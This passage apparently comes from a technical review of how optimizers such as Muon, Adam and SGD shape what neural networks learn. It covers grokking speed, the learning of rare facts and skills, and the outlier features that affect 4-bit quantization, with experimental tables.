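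In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi searched over settings for Muon and AdamW. At the settings they selected, the median run grokked after 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW, a ratio of 1.54. But they chose the AdamW setting for stability as well as speed. The fastest runs in the two searches took 5,400 steps with Muon and 6,300 with AdamW, a ratio of 1.17. The model eventually grokked at all nine Muon settings and at seven of the eleven AdamW settings, so Muon may be easier to tune, though the two searches covered different ranges.

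Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, also tuned each optimizer and found AdamW faster. At their best settings, AdamW took 650 steps and Muon took 875, although only two of the three AdamW runs at that setting grokked. In a network with 24 layers, ordinary Muon did not grok. Muon therefore groks sooner than AdamW at some common settings, but careful tuning of AdamW can shrink or reverse that lead.

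The results for SGD depend heavily on weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that with a weight decay of 1.0, SGD never memorized the training examples, because the decay overwhelmed learning from the first step. AdamW could still learn with the same value, since its steps don't shrink when the gradients are small. Shirodkar found that SGD can also grok when the decay is weaker. Comparing the two optimizers at the same weight decay can therefore wrongly suggest that SGD can't grok.

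### Different features behind the same answers

The solution a network finds is better evidence of which features it learned than how fast it groks. Networks that grok modular addition usually represent each number by a few waves of different frequencies, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. Wang measured the frequencies in the embeddings at the moment of grokking. A few frequencies dominated with AdamW, while the embeddings trained with Muon used all frequencies almost equally. The largest singular value of the weights was 15.9 with AdamW and 5.5 with Muon.

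AdamW trained the embeddings in both cases and changed them by about the same amount, so the optimizer used for the hidden matrices affected features in the embeddings, which it did not train. Wang's measure averages over the whole embedding table, so it can't show what individual neurons do.

Janati and colleagues warn about a common check of such solutions, in which researchers keep only the wave components that depend on the sum of the two numbers and test whether the network still gives the right answers. This filter averages over all inputs with the same sum, so even a lookup table of memorized training examples would pass if it contained at least one example of every answer. High accuracy after filtering therefore can't show that two networks use the same method.

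They also found that the networks often lost their accuracy again after grokking. This happened with all nine Muon settings and with four of the seven AdamW settings that had grokked. To locate the fault in five Muon runs, they combined parts of the network from just before and just after one damaging update. The output layer from before the update still worked with the features from after it, but the updated output layer failed even with the earlier features. When they trained a new linear classifier on the failed networks' features, using only the training examples, it reached between 98.2% and 100% accuracy. The features learned with Muon were therefore still usable, and the damage was in the output layer, which AdamW trains.

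Rounding errors caused the collapse. When the training loss is almost zero, they distort its gradient, and AdamW's division by past gradient sizes can turn these small errors into large steps. When Janati and colleagues computed the loss more accurately, none of the five runs had such a collapse through step 100,000. But in networks with normalization layers, four new runs collapsed even with the accurate loss. Updates to the embeddings caused the damage in these runs. New classifiers recovered anywhere from 3% to 94% accuracy, so some of these networks had lost most of their usable information.

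## Experiments with unequal data: rare facts and rare skills

In the experiments with shortcuts, researchers chose how strong each feature was. In ordinary text, features also differ greatly in how often they occur. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation, the $k$-th most frequent word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this law exactly, the most common token would make up 8.8% of the text, and the 10,000th would appear about once in every 114,000 tokens. The roughly 170 most common tokens would make up half of the text. Researchers call such data heavy-tailed because the many rare items together make up a large part of it.

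### Why gradient descent neglects rare words

The training loss is an average over examples, so a token that occurs 1,000 times as often as another has about 1,000 times as much influence on the gradient. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrated the consequence with a toy loss. Each token has a frequency $\pi_k$ and a single weight $w_k$ that should shrink to zero. With learning rate $\alpha$, gradient descent gives

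$$w_k(t)=(1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k(0).$$

In gradient descent, a learning rate of $1/\pi_1$ removes the error on the most common token in one step, and a much higher rate makes training unstable. At a rate of $1/\pi_1$, a token that is 1,000 times rarer takes 693 steps to halve its error. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, whatever its token's frequency.

Kunstner and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on every group. This helps explain why Adam's lead over SGD is larger for language than for images, since image datasets usually have about the same number of examples in each class.

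To test whether the imbalance was the cause, they added it to MNIST. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and created about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and adding a barcode in the corner. On the original dataset, gradient descent and Adam both brought the loss to zero. On the enlarged dataset, gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half of the data, but Adam learned both halves.

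These runs used full batches, so gradient descent's failure wasn't caused by small batches missing the rare classes. In a small transformer, sign descent did about as well as Adam, while gradient descent with a fixed step length closed little of the gap between common and rare classes. The direction of Adam's step therefore seems to matter more than its length. SGD also improved when Kunstner and colleagues gave rare classes more weight in the loss.

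They also proved that the loss on class $k$ falls as $1/(\pi_kt)$ under gradient flow, but exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that doesn't depend on $\pi_k$. The proof assumes that each class has its own input coordinate, which they acknowledge favors sign descent. Muon doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so later studies have tested whether it learns rare items better than Adam does.

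### Facts as directions in a weight matrix

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, explain Muon's effect by treating some of a transformer's weight matrices as associative memories. An associative memory returns a stored output when it receives the matching input. Let the vector $s_i$ stand for a question, such as "the capital of France", and $o_i$ for its answer, "Paris". A matrix can store many such facts as a sum of outer products:

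$$W=\sum_i o_i s_i^\top .$$

If the question vectors are perpendicular and have length one, then $Ws_i=o_i$, so $W$ returns the right answer to every question. If the answer vectors are perpendicular too, each fact is one singular direction of $W$, and all facts have the same strength. In the gradient, however, each fact's strength depends on how often it occurs.

Suppose that a matrix has to store two facts, one making up 90% of the examples and the other 10%. We train it from zero with squared error and very small steps. If the vectors lie along the coordinates, the first step of gradient descent is proportional to $\operatorname{diag}(0.9,0.1)$. Sign descent and spectral descent both turn this into the identity, which strengthens the two facts equally. If the vectors are instead the sum and difference of the coordinates, the first step of gradient descent is proportional to

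$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Spectral descent again takes the identity as its step, but sign descent takes the all-ones matrix, which strengthens only the common fact. The table shows how much of the rare fact the matrix has learned by the time it has learned 90% of the common one:

| Rule | Facts along the coordinates | Rotated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 23% | 23% |
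| Sign descent | 90% | 10% |
| Spectral descent | 90% | 90% |

In the rotated case, sign descent does not start learning the rare fact until it has learned 89% of the common one. By then the error on the common fact, weighted by frequency, has fallen to the level of the error on the rare fact. If training continues, all three rules learn both facts completely.

The difference is larger with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, than with squared error. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the loss at time $t$ on a fact with frequency $p$ falls as $1/(pt)$ under gradient descent, so a fact that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under spectral descent, the loss on every fact falls exponentially and at nearly the same rate.

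Li and colleagues also studied training data in which some answers are wrong. They divided the facts into groups whose frequencies follow a power law, proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ for group $i$. The loss above its minimum falls roughly as $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps of spectral descent, but no faster than about $1/T^{1-1/\beta}$ with gradient descent. For $\beta=2$, doubling the number of steps removes about 75% of the remaining excess with spectral descent and at most about 29% with gradient descent.

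### How uneven Adam can be

Wang and colleagues proved a result that compares all three rules. In their model, $K$ facts have perpendicular vectors of length one, and some of the facts are more frequent than the rest. Training takes one step from zero, just large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of $1-\epsilon$. The theorem then bounds the probability of the right answer for the worst-learned fact:

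| Rule | Probability for the worst-learned fact |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | at most of order $\epsilon^{-r}K^{r-1}$, where $r$ is the lowest frequency divided by the highest |
| Spectral descent | at least $1-\epsilon\,(1+O(\log K/K))$ |
| Sign descent | between $1-\epsilon$ and order $\epsilon^{-0.7}K^{-0.3}$ or less, depending on the vectors |

In their simulations, 20% of 999 facts made up 80% of the data, so a common fact was 16 times as frequent as a rare one. According to the exact formula behind the theorem, when gradient descent gives a common fact a probability of 90%, it gives a rare fact only 0.18%, barely better than guessing. Spectral descent gives the rare fact nearly 90% too. Wang and colleagues extended the result for spectral descent to any number of steps.

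The theorem by Wang and colleagues shows that sign descent can learn facts unevenly, but in their unfavorable example the neglected facts can be common ones. They built the vectors in blocks of three, and which facts fall behind depends on their position in the block. The exponents 0.7 and 0.3 don't depend on the facts' frequencies.

The assumption of perpendicular vectors seems reasonable for real models. Wang and colleagues measured the vectors entering and leaving feed-forward layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for 3,000 facts, and the average angles were close to 90 degrees. However, the theorem leaves out momentum and Adam's running averages.

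### Which matrices benefit from Muon

If Muon helps because it makes the network store facts evenly, it should help most in the matrices that store facts. Earlier research had located facts in the feed-forward layers (MLPs) and in the value and output matrices of attention, which determine what each position contributes. It had not located them in the query and key matrices, which determine how much each position contributes.

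Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 160 million parameters on web text for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. The last column shows how much of the gap between Adam and full Muon each combination closed:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
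| First feed-forward matrix | 3.717 | 58% |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value, output and both feed-forward matrices | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of the above | 3.565 | 100% |

The gains overlap, since the separate shares add up to far more than 100%. The query and key matrices contribute little even though they have exactly as many weights as the value and output matrices. The feed-forward matrices are larger, so Wang and colleagues also used Muon on only one feed-forward matrix in every other layer, to match the number of query and key weights. The loss still fell by about 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the query and key matrices.

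The pattern also held in a model with 700 million parameters and with gated feed-forward layers, a common variant with a third matrix. For gated layers, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in the first version of their paper that Muon closed 95% of the gap without training the query and key matrices.

The experiment changes the optimizer for one part of the model at a time, so it is good evidence about where Muon lowers the loss. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because value, output and feed-forward matrices do more than store facts, and a lower average loss doesn't show which facts the model has learned.

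Wang and colleagues also found that, throughout training, Muon gave the value-output and feed-forward matrices more even singular values and a higher effective rank than Adam did. Muon's results hardly varied across ten random starting points, whereas Adam's varied considerably. The researchers interpret the more even singular values as a sign that the model stores common and rare knowledge with similar strength.

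This inference is weak because Muon's steps have even singular values whatever the data contain, so their sum will tend to be more even too. Muon also evened out the singular values of the query and key matrices, but using it there barely improved the loss, so even singular values are not enough to make Muon useful.

### Recalling common and rare people

A more direct test used invented biographies. Wang and colleagues trained a model of the same size to answer questions about 32,768 fictional people, such as where they were born and which company they worked for. The most common person appeared in 196,608 training questions, while half of the people appeared in only six each. The table shows how often the model got the first token of the answer right, in percent:

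| Training questions per person | Muon, 2,000 steps | Adam, 2,000 steps | Muon, 5,000 steps | Adam, 5,000 steps | Muon, 10,000 steps | Adam, 10,000 steps | SGD, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 85 | 31 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 42 |
| 24 | 39 | 15 | 96 | 30 | 100 | 89 | 29 |
| 6 | 14 | 9 | 32 | 11 | 98 | 26 | 13 |

All three optimizers quickly learned the answers for the most common people. After 10,000 steps, Muon had also learned almost all of the answers for the rarest people, while Adam had learned only about a quarter. Muon's result again depended on which matrices it trained. Accuracy on the rarest people was 95% when Muon trained only the value, output and feed-forward matrices, but 29% when it trained only the query and key matrices.

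Wang and colleagues then made the data more balanced. The gap between Muon and Adam shrank, and it almost disappeared when every person appeared equally often. Token frequencies still followed Zipf's law even then, so they alone can't explain Muon's advantage on this task. The advantage depends on how unequal the frequencies of the facts are. This goes beyond the finding of Kunstner and colleagues, who varied the frequency of the labels a model had to predict.

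On ordinary Wikipedia text, Muon's lead over Adam in training loss also grew as tokens became rarer. However, the biography task measures how well a model memorizes, so it doesn't show whether a model trained with Muon can use a rare fact in a new context, or whether it would memorize a rare mistake just as readily.

### Rare classes in images and stories

Vasudeva and colleagues tested their theory of unequal classes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. They kept 20 times as many training images in half the classes as in the other half. For CIFAR-10, this meant 5,000 images in each common class and 250 in each rare one. After one pass through the CIFAR-10 data, the network trained with Muon correctly classified about 20% of the test images from the rare classes. The networks trained with sign descent or with gradient descent of fixed step length, both with momentum,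 classified fewer than 10% correctly.

On CIFAR-10, the optimizers performed similarly when all classes were equally common, and Muon's lead grew with the imbalance. The degree of imbalance mattered less on CIFAR-100. Muon also beat Adam on the rare classes in both datasets. However, when the network was pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, Adam did best on the rare CIFAR-10 classes.

Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a four-layer transformer on 500 short children's stories. Its predictions improved faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam, both for the rarer half of the tokens and for the most common fifth. This experiment tests rapid learning from very little text, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

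In other experiments, Adam did about as well as Muon. On the MNIST digits with barcodes, Adam, Shampoo and Muon all learned the rare classes that gradient descent neglected. The evidence that Muon beats gradient descent on rare items is therefore much more consistent than the evidence that it beats Adam. These experiments may also understate what Muon can do, because Vasudeva and colleagues used one round of its polynomial per step instead of the usual five, and a single round only partly evens out the singular values.

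They also tried a remedy that doesn't require a new optimizer, which was to give rare examples more weight in the loss. They tested it on digits whose color usually matched the label, giving more weight to the rare combinations of color and digit. Very early in training, gradient descent with these weights did better on the rare combinations than Muon with the ordinary loss. Unlike Muon, the weighting requires knowing which examples belong to rare groups. Combining Muon with the weights worked better still.

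### Rare skills

A language model also has to learn skills that some kinds of text require more often than others. Researchers study this with a task called multitask sparse parity, which *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes in detail. The input is a string of zeros and ones in two parts. A single 1 in the first part marks which skill the example requires, and the second part contains the data for that skill.

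Each skill depends on its own small set of positions in the second part, and the answer is whether those positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. If a skill uses positions 2, 3 and 5, the answer for the data 01101 is odd, because all three positions contain ones. Changing any of these three bits changes the answer, while changing positions 1 or 4 has no effect. When the data is random, a network that uses only two of the three positions does no better than guessing, so it has to find the whole set. Researchers can make a skill rare by choosing its marker less often.

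*On How Muon Reshapes Skill Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that networks trained with Muon learn these skills more nearly in parallel than networks trained with other optimizers. It introduces a measure of how parallel or sequential learning is, called Skill Acquisition Lag. The average loss can't distinguish parallel from sequential learning, because a network that has half learned every skill may have the same loss as one that has mastered half of them.

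Vasudeva and colleagues found a smaller advantage for Muon in a more natural mixture of 18,000 children's stories and 2,000 arithmetic sequences. In each sequence, the model saw two numbers and the results of adding a hidden constant to them, and it had to add the same constant to a third number. With Muon, the model learned the stories and the arithmetic at more similar rates than with SGD, and it did better on the arithmetic. Adam performed about as well as Muon.

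Two of these studies also tested in-context linear regression, in which a model infers a hidden linear rule from examples, and their results seem to disagree. *On How Muon Reshapes Skill Learning Dynamics* shows that, in a simple version of the task, how fast Muon converges doesn't depend on how unequal the tasks or the inputs are. For gradient descent it does, with or without a fixed step length. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on this task, with some groups of rules rarer than others, and found no advantage for Muon over Adam. Both optimizers learned the common group and barely improved on the rare one.

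These results are compatible because one study compares Muon with gradient descent and the other compares it with Adam. Wang and colleagues also argue that this task relies mainly on the query and key matrices, where Muon had helped little before. A full transformer may still fail to learn a rare skill despite Muon's even steps.

### Does Muon only learn rare items earlier?

In several of these models, Muon's advantage is temporary. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that in their linear model, spectral descent's lead over gradient descent on the rarest class grows at least in proportion to time until spectral descent has fitted that class, but gradient descent eventually reaches the same solution. In Li and colleagues' associative memory, if some training answers are wrong, every solution with the lowest loss makes the same predictions, so the optimizers differ only in how long they take.

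A small experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues shows the same pattern. They trained a two-layer linear model to map 12 plants and animals to their attributes. Gradient descent learned the broad distinction between plants and animals first, while Muon learned broad and narrow categories at similar rates. By step 120, both models performed perfectly. In the Dominoes experiment too, Muon led early in worst-group accuracy, but Adam caught up.

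Comparing models at the same loss shows how evenly they learn the facts, separately from how fast they learn. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for their one-layer memory, measuring how much the probability of the right answer differed between the best-learned and worst-learned facts. At the same average loss, this gap was much smaller with spectral descent than with gradient descent. Sign descent resembled one or the other, depending on the vectors. With every optimizer, the gap grew at first as the loss fell, then shrank as the model learned all the facts.

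Wang and colleagues compared the biography models only after equal numbers of steps, but their results allow a rough comparison at equal progress. With gated feed-forward layers, Muon after 2,000 steps and Adam after 5,000 had similar accuracy on people with 96 training questions (90% and 93%). On people with 24 questions, Muon had 48% accuracy and Adam had 22%. If Muon only learned faster than Adam, it should have been slightly behind in both groups. Muon therefore seems to learn more evenly across people as well as faster, at least partway through training.

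It is unclear whether this difference would last through much longer training. Wang and colleagues stopped after 10,000 steps, when Adam's accuracy on the rarest people was still rising. Vasudeva and colleagues trained on the unequal CIFAR data for 200 passes, and Muon's advantage on rare classes was largest early on. But even a temporary advantage can matter for a language model if training stops before the model has learned the rarest facts.

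## Experiments on outlier features: why Adam singles out coordinates

When features are rotated relative to the coordinates of a weight matrix, Adam learns them in a different order, while SGD and Muon behave as before. In trained transformers, this dependence on coordinates seems to produce outlier features, which are a few coordinates of the activations that grow far larger than all the others. Researchers can test this directly by changing the optimizer and keeping the rest of the network the same.

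### Why no coordinate should be special

A transformer passes a vector from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector $x$ by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$. Now take any rotation $R$ and replace every $W_{\text{out}}$ by $RW_{\text{out}}$ and every $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$. The residual stream becomes $Rx$, but each layer still receives

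$$W_{\text{in}}R^\top Rx=W_{\text{in}}x .$$

Every coordinate of the residual stream has changed, but the network still computes the same function. The function therefore doesn't make any coordinate more meaningful than another. If a feature points in an arbitrary direction, each of the $d$ coordinates should receive about $1/\sqrt d$ of the feature's size, or about 3% for $d=1{,}280$.

A network has a privileged basis if its coordinates have special statistics that random directions lack. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model with 200 million parameters and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its activation ever exceeded 6 in absolute value on a test batch. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. Tim Dettmers had earlier reported outliers up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate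 in large transformers.

### Which optimizers depend on the coordinates

If we train $QW$ instead of $W$, where $Q$ is a rotation, the gradient becomes $QG$ instead of $G$. An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if its step is then also the old step multiplied by $Q$. SGD and Muon both pass this test:

$$\text{SGD:}\quad QG\;\mapsto\;QG=Q\,(G),$$

$$\text{Muon:}\quad QG=(QU)\Sigma V^\top\;\mapsto\;(QU)V^\top=Q\,(UV^\top).$$

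Momentum doesn't change this, since the sum of rotated gradients equals the rotated sum of the gradients. Muon's polynomial approximation also passes the test because it uses only products such as $MM^\top M$, and $(QM)(QM)^\top(QM)=Q\,MM^\top M$. In their ideal form, Shampoo and SOAP pass too, since their tables of past gradients rotate along with the gradients.

Adam fails the test because, in general, $\operatorname{sign}(QG)\ne Q\operatorname{sign}(G)$. For the earlier example gradient, sign descent moved only along the strong direction in the original coordinates but equally along both directions in the rotated ones.

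Random Gaussian weights have the same distribution after any rotation, so if every training step is rotation-equivariant and the architecture has no preferred coordinates, a trained network is exactly as likely as any rotated copy of itself. A large feature could then line up with a single coordinate only by chance. This guarantee doesn't hold with Adam, so outlier features become possible, but the symmetry argument doesn't predict whether they will appear or how large they will be.

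### Three versions of kurtosis

Researchers detect outliers without choosing a threshold by using kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. They define it in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Elhage and colleagues measure the kurtosis of each token's activation vector. They treat the vector's coordinates as samples from a distribution, divide the fourth moment around the mean by the squared variance, and average the result over many tokens. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like Gaussian samples, which have a kurtosis of 3, so a higher value indicates a privileged basis. A value of 3 doesn't rule one out, since the features could have Gaussian activations. Other papers report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that the baseline is 0.

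He and colleagues average over the inputs first. They compute the root mean square $s_j$ of each coordinate over all inputs and then

$$\operatorname{Kurt}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This equals 1 if all coordinates have the same typical size and approaches the width $d$ if one coordinate dominates completely. For a width of 768 with one coordinate 20 times as large as the rest, it is

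$$\frac{(20^4+767)/768}{\left((20^2+767)/768\right)^2}=\frac{209.3}{2.31}\approx 91 .$$

If the other 767 coordinates vary like Gaussian samples, the per-token kurtosis of the same vector is also about 91, and the excess kurtosis is about 88. The three measures therefore give similar values for a severe outlier and differ mainly near their baselines of 1, 3 and 0.

The two measures can also differ when a coordinate is large on only a few tokens. If a coordinate reaches 20 on one token in a thousand and is ordinary on the rest, the per-token kurtosis of that token is 91, but the measure of He and colleagues stays at about 1.

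### Why engineers care about outliers

Much of this research comes from work on quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to make a model smaller and faster. A simple scheme scales a vector so that its largest entry fits at the end of an evenly spaced grid, then rounds every entry to the nearest grid point. With 4 bits, the grid consists of the integers from −7 to 7. If the largest entry is 20, the grid points are $20/7\approx2.9$ apart on the original scale, and every entry below 1.4 in absolute value rounds to zero. In the example above, one outlier would cause the other 767 coordinates to round to zero. With 8 bits, the grid points are only 0.16 apart, so the rounding errors are much smaller.

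### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues considered three parts of a transformer and its training that depend on coordinates: layer normalization, rounding errors and Adam. Layer normalization subtracts the mean over the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own trainable scale. They replaced it with a version that skips the mean and uses one scale for all coordinates, so it works the same way after any rotation. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were at least as pronounced.

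Rounding errors could favor certain coordinates because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. A network might therefore benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the weights of the finished model. The loss changed less than it did between training runs with different random seeds, so the model didn't need its original coordinates to compute accurately.

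Rounding could still affect the gradients during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. Both performed as well as the original model, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

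The model with a single shared rotation still had outliers, but they appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations. The weights are also stored in these coordinates, and Adam rescales its steps in them. With a different rotation at every point, only small traces of outliers remained. Outliers therefore seem to need many layers that favor the same coordinates, since each layer alone has only a weak effect.

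These results made Adam the most likely cause, but Elhage and colleagues had not changed the optimizer, and they said an unknown mechanism might still be involved.

### Changing the optimizer

In a transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on short children's stories, excess kurtosis rises above 100 with Adam but stays near 0 with SGD and momentum. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so too little training can't explain why it produces no outliers.

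*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Per-token kurtosis, which has a baseline of 3, was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which keeps Adam's average of squared gradients but drops the average of the gradients. It was 5.0 with SGD and momentum and 3.2 with plain SGD, although both SGD runs were eight times as long. Rescaling each weight's update by its past gradients thus produces outliers, while momentum alone produces hardly any.

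They then built an optimizer, OrthoAdam, that tests the role of the coordinates more directly. It draws a fixed random rotation for each weight matrix, rotates the gradient, applies Adam and rotates the step back. The model itself has no extra rotations. OrthoAdam reached nearly the same perplexity as Adam (26.8 against 26.6), and kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

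OrthoAdam still depends on coordinates, because it runs Adam in a particular rotated coordinate system. But the rotation differs from matrix to matrix, so the layers share no coordinates in which to build up an outlier. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that a different rotation at every point nearly eliminated the outliers.

OrthoAdam removed the outliers only together with two changes to the model. The first concerns normalization. The table shows the kurtosis for three types:

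| Normalization | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for all coordinates | 140 | 3.0 |
| Layer normalization | 245 | 188 |
| RMS normalization with a scale for each coordinate | 230 | 381 |

Giving each coordinate its own scale also singles out coordinates. With such scales, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis only slightly or even increased it. Removing the scales but keeping Adam wasn't enough either.

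The second change concerns attention. The usual softmax function forces the attention weights of each head to add up to 1. A head that has nothing useful to contribute must still attend to something, and it usually picks the first token. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that a head can attend to nothing. In longer training runs of the same GPT-2 model, all with a single normalization scale, they measured the first token separately:

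| Training | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 515 | 142 |
| Adam, changed softmax | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 |
| OrthoAdam, changed softmax | 10 | 7 |

OrthoAdam mainly removed the outliers that appear on ordinary tokens, while the changed softmax affected only the first token when Adam was the optimizer. This suggests two phenomena with different causes. The separation did not hold in a Llama-type model of the same size, where OrthoAdam alone had practically no effect on either kind of token, but both changes together again reduced kurtosis to below 7.

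The combination also made quantization much less harmful. Rounding the weights of a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578 with Adam and the usual softmax, but only from 13.3 to 13.6 with both changes.

### Learning rate, Adam's constant and learned rotations

Bobby He and colleagues studied which training settings affect outlier features, mostly in transformers with about 130 million parameters and a width of 768. Lowering AdamW's peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outlier features without slowing training. They also split the growth of kurtosis into terms with different powers of the learning rate, and found that most of the growth came from terms with powers higher than the first. This may explain why large steps increase outlier features so much.

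Raising Adam's constant $\epsilon$, which makes its steps more like those of SGD, had a similar effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but made training much slower.

He and colleagues also compared AdamW with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates learned from past gradients. They then compared Adafactor with a version that uses the same kind of learned coordinates and is close to Shampoo. Rotation greatly reduced the outliers in both pairs, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of Adam. SOAP learned slightly faster per step than AdamW, so slower training can't explain its lower kurtosis. SGD also produced weaker outliers than Adam in a simple network without attention, on an image task where the two learn at similar speeds.

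To see the effect on quantization, they trained a small model of the OPT family, with 125 million parameters, and then rounded its weights and activations to 8 bits. These are the results for a standard transformer with layer normalization before each block (Pre-LN):

| Settings for the Pre-LN model | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 ± 50.1 |
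| AdamW, no dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 ± 25.0 |
| AdamW, no dropout, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 ± 10.7 |
| As above, with larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 ± 87.5 |
| SOAP, no dropout, higher learning rate | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 ± 0.12 |

The fairest comparison for SOAP is the AdamW run with the same learning rate and $\epsilon$, and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Rounding raised perplexity by 43.6 in that run and by 1.6 with SOAP. Kurtosis alone can be misleading, because the run with a larger $\epsilon$ had lower kurtosis than the run above it, but rounding did far more damage.

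### How much depends on the architecture

He and colleagues also designed a transformer block without the usual normalization layers. To keep training stable, it scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream and normalizes only the queries and keys in attention. With the same settings as the SOAP comparison, the two interventions can be separated:

| Architecture and optimizer | Kurtosis | Increase in perplexity from rounding |
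|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN, AdamW | 61.4 | 43.6 |
| Pre-LN, SOAP | 5.1 | 1.63 |
| New block, AdamW | 12.0 | 0.64 |
| New block, SOAP | 1.2 | 0.16 |

SOAP alone removed 96% of the damage from rounding, and the new block alone removed 99%. These shares total more than 100%, so it makes little sense to divide the outliers between the optimizer and the architecture. Extreme outliers in this experiment required both AdamW and normalization layers. He et al. also attribute the outliers in large language models to an interaction of the two.

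An equation in their paper helps to explain how this interaction works. Let $X$ contain one activation vector for each of $n$ inputs, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Let $c_{ij}$ be the average product of coordinates $i$ and $j$ over the inputs, and let $\rho_{\alpha\beta}$ be the average product of inputs $\alpha$ and $\beta$ over the coordinates. Then

$$\operatorname{Kurt}+\frac1d\sum_{i\ne j}c_{ij}^2=\frac{d}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\rho_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

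The right side measures how similar a layer's vectors are for different inputs. It is large if the vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change this total, only how it is split between the two terms on the left. For example, if all inputs produce the same vector, the total is $d$. The kurtosis is then $d$ if the vector lies along one coordinate, but only 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them.

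The architecture thus influences how similar the inputs look, and so how large the kurtosis can get, while the optimizer influences how much of this total ends up in single coordinates. In a Pre-LN model with 1.2 billion parameters trained with AdamW, the layer with the highest kurtosis, over 1,000, also had the most similar inputs, with an average correlation above 0.8. The equation doesn't explain why Adam concentrates the shared direction in a few coordinates, and He and colleagues leave a theory of this to future work.

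### Training on a trillion tokens without outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent outliers at a more realistic scale. They considered Shampoo and SOAP too expensive, since Shampoo reduced training speed by about 25% on their hardware, and used Muon instead, which cost about 2%. They also changed the architecture in two ways:

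- Each normalization layer has a single scale for all coordinates.
- An extra trainable matrix follows the input embeddings, and another precedes the output layer.

Adam still trains the embeddings, so outlier coordinates may appear there. The extra matrices compensate because they can spread any outliers over many coordinates before they reach the rest of the network. After training, engineers can multiply these matrices into the embedding tables, so the finished model needs no special software.

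To find out what each change contributes, Park and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, before and after rounding to 4 bits:

| Optimizer | Single scale | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, including embeddings | No | No | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
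| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | No | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | No | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | Yes | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

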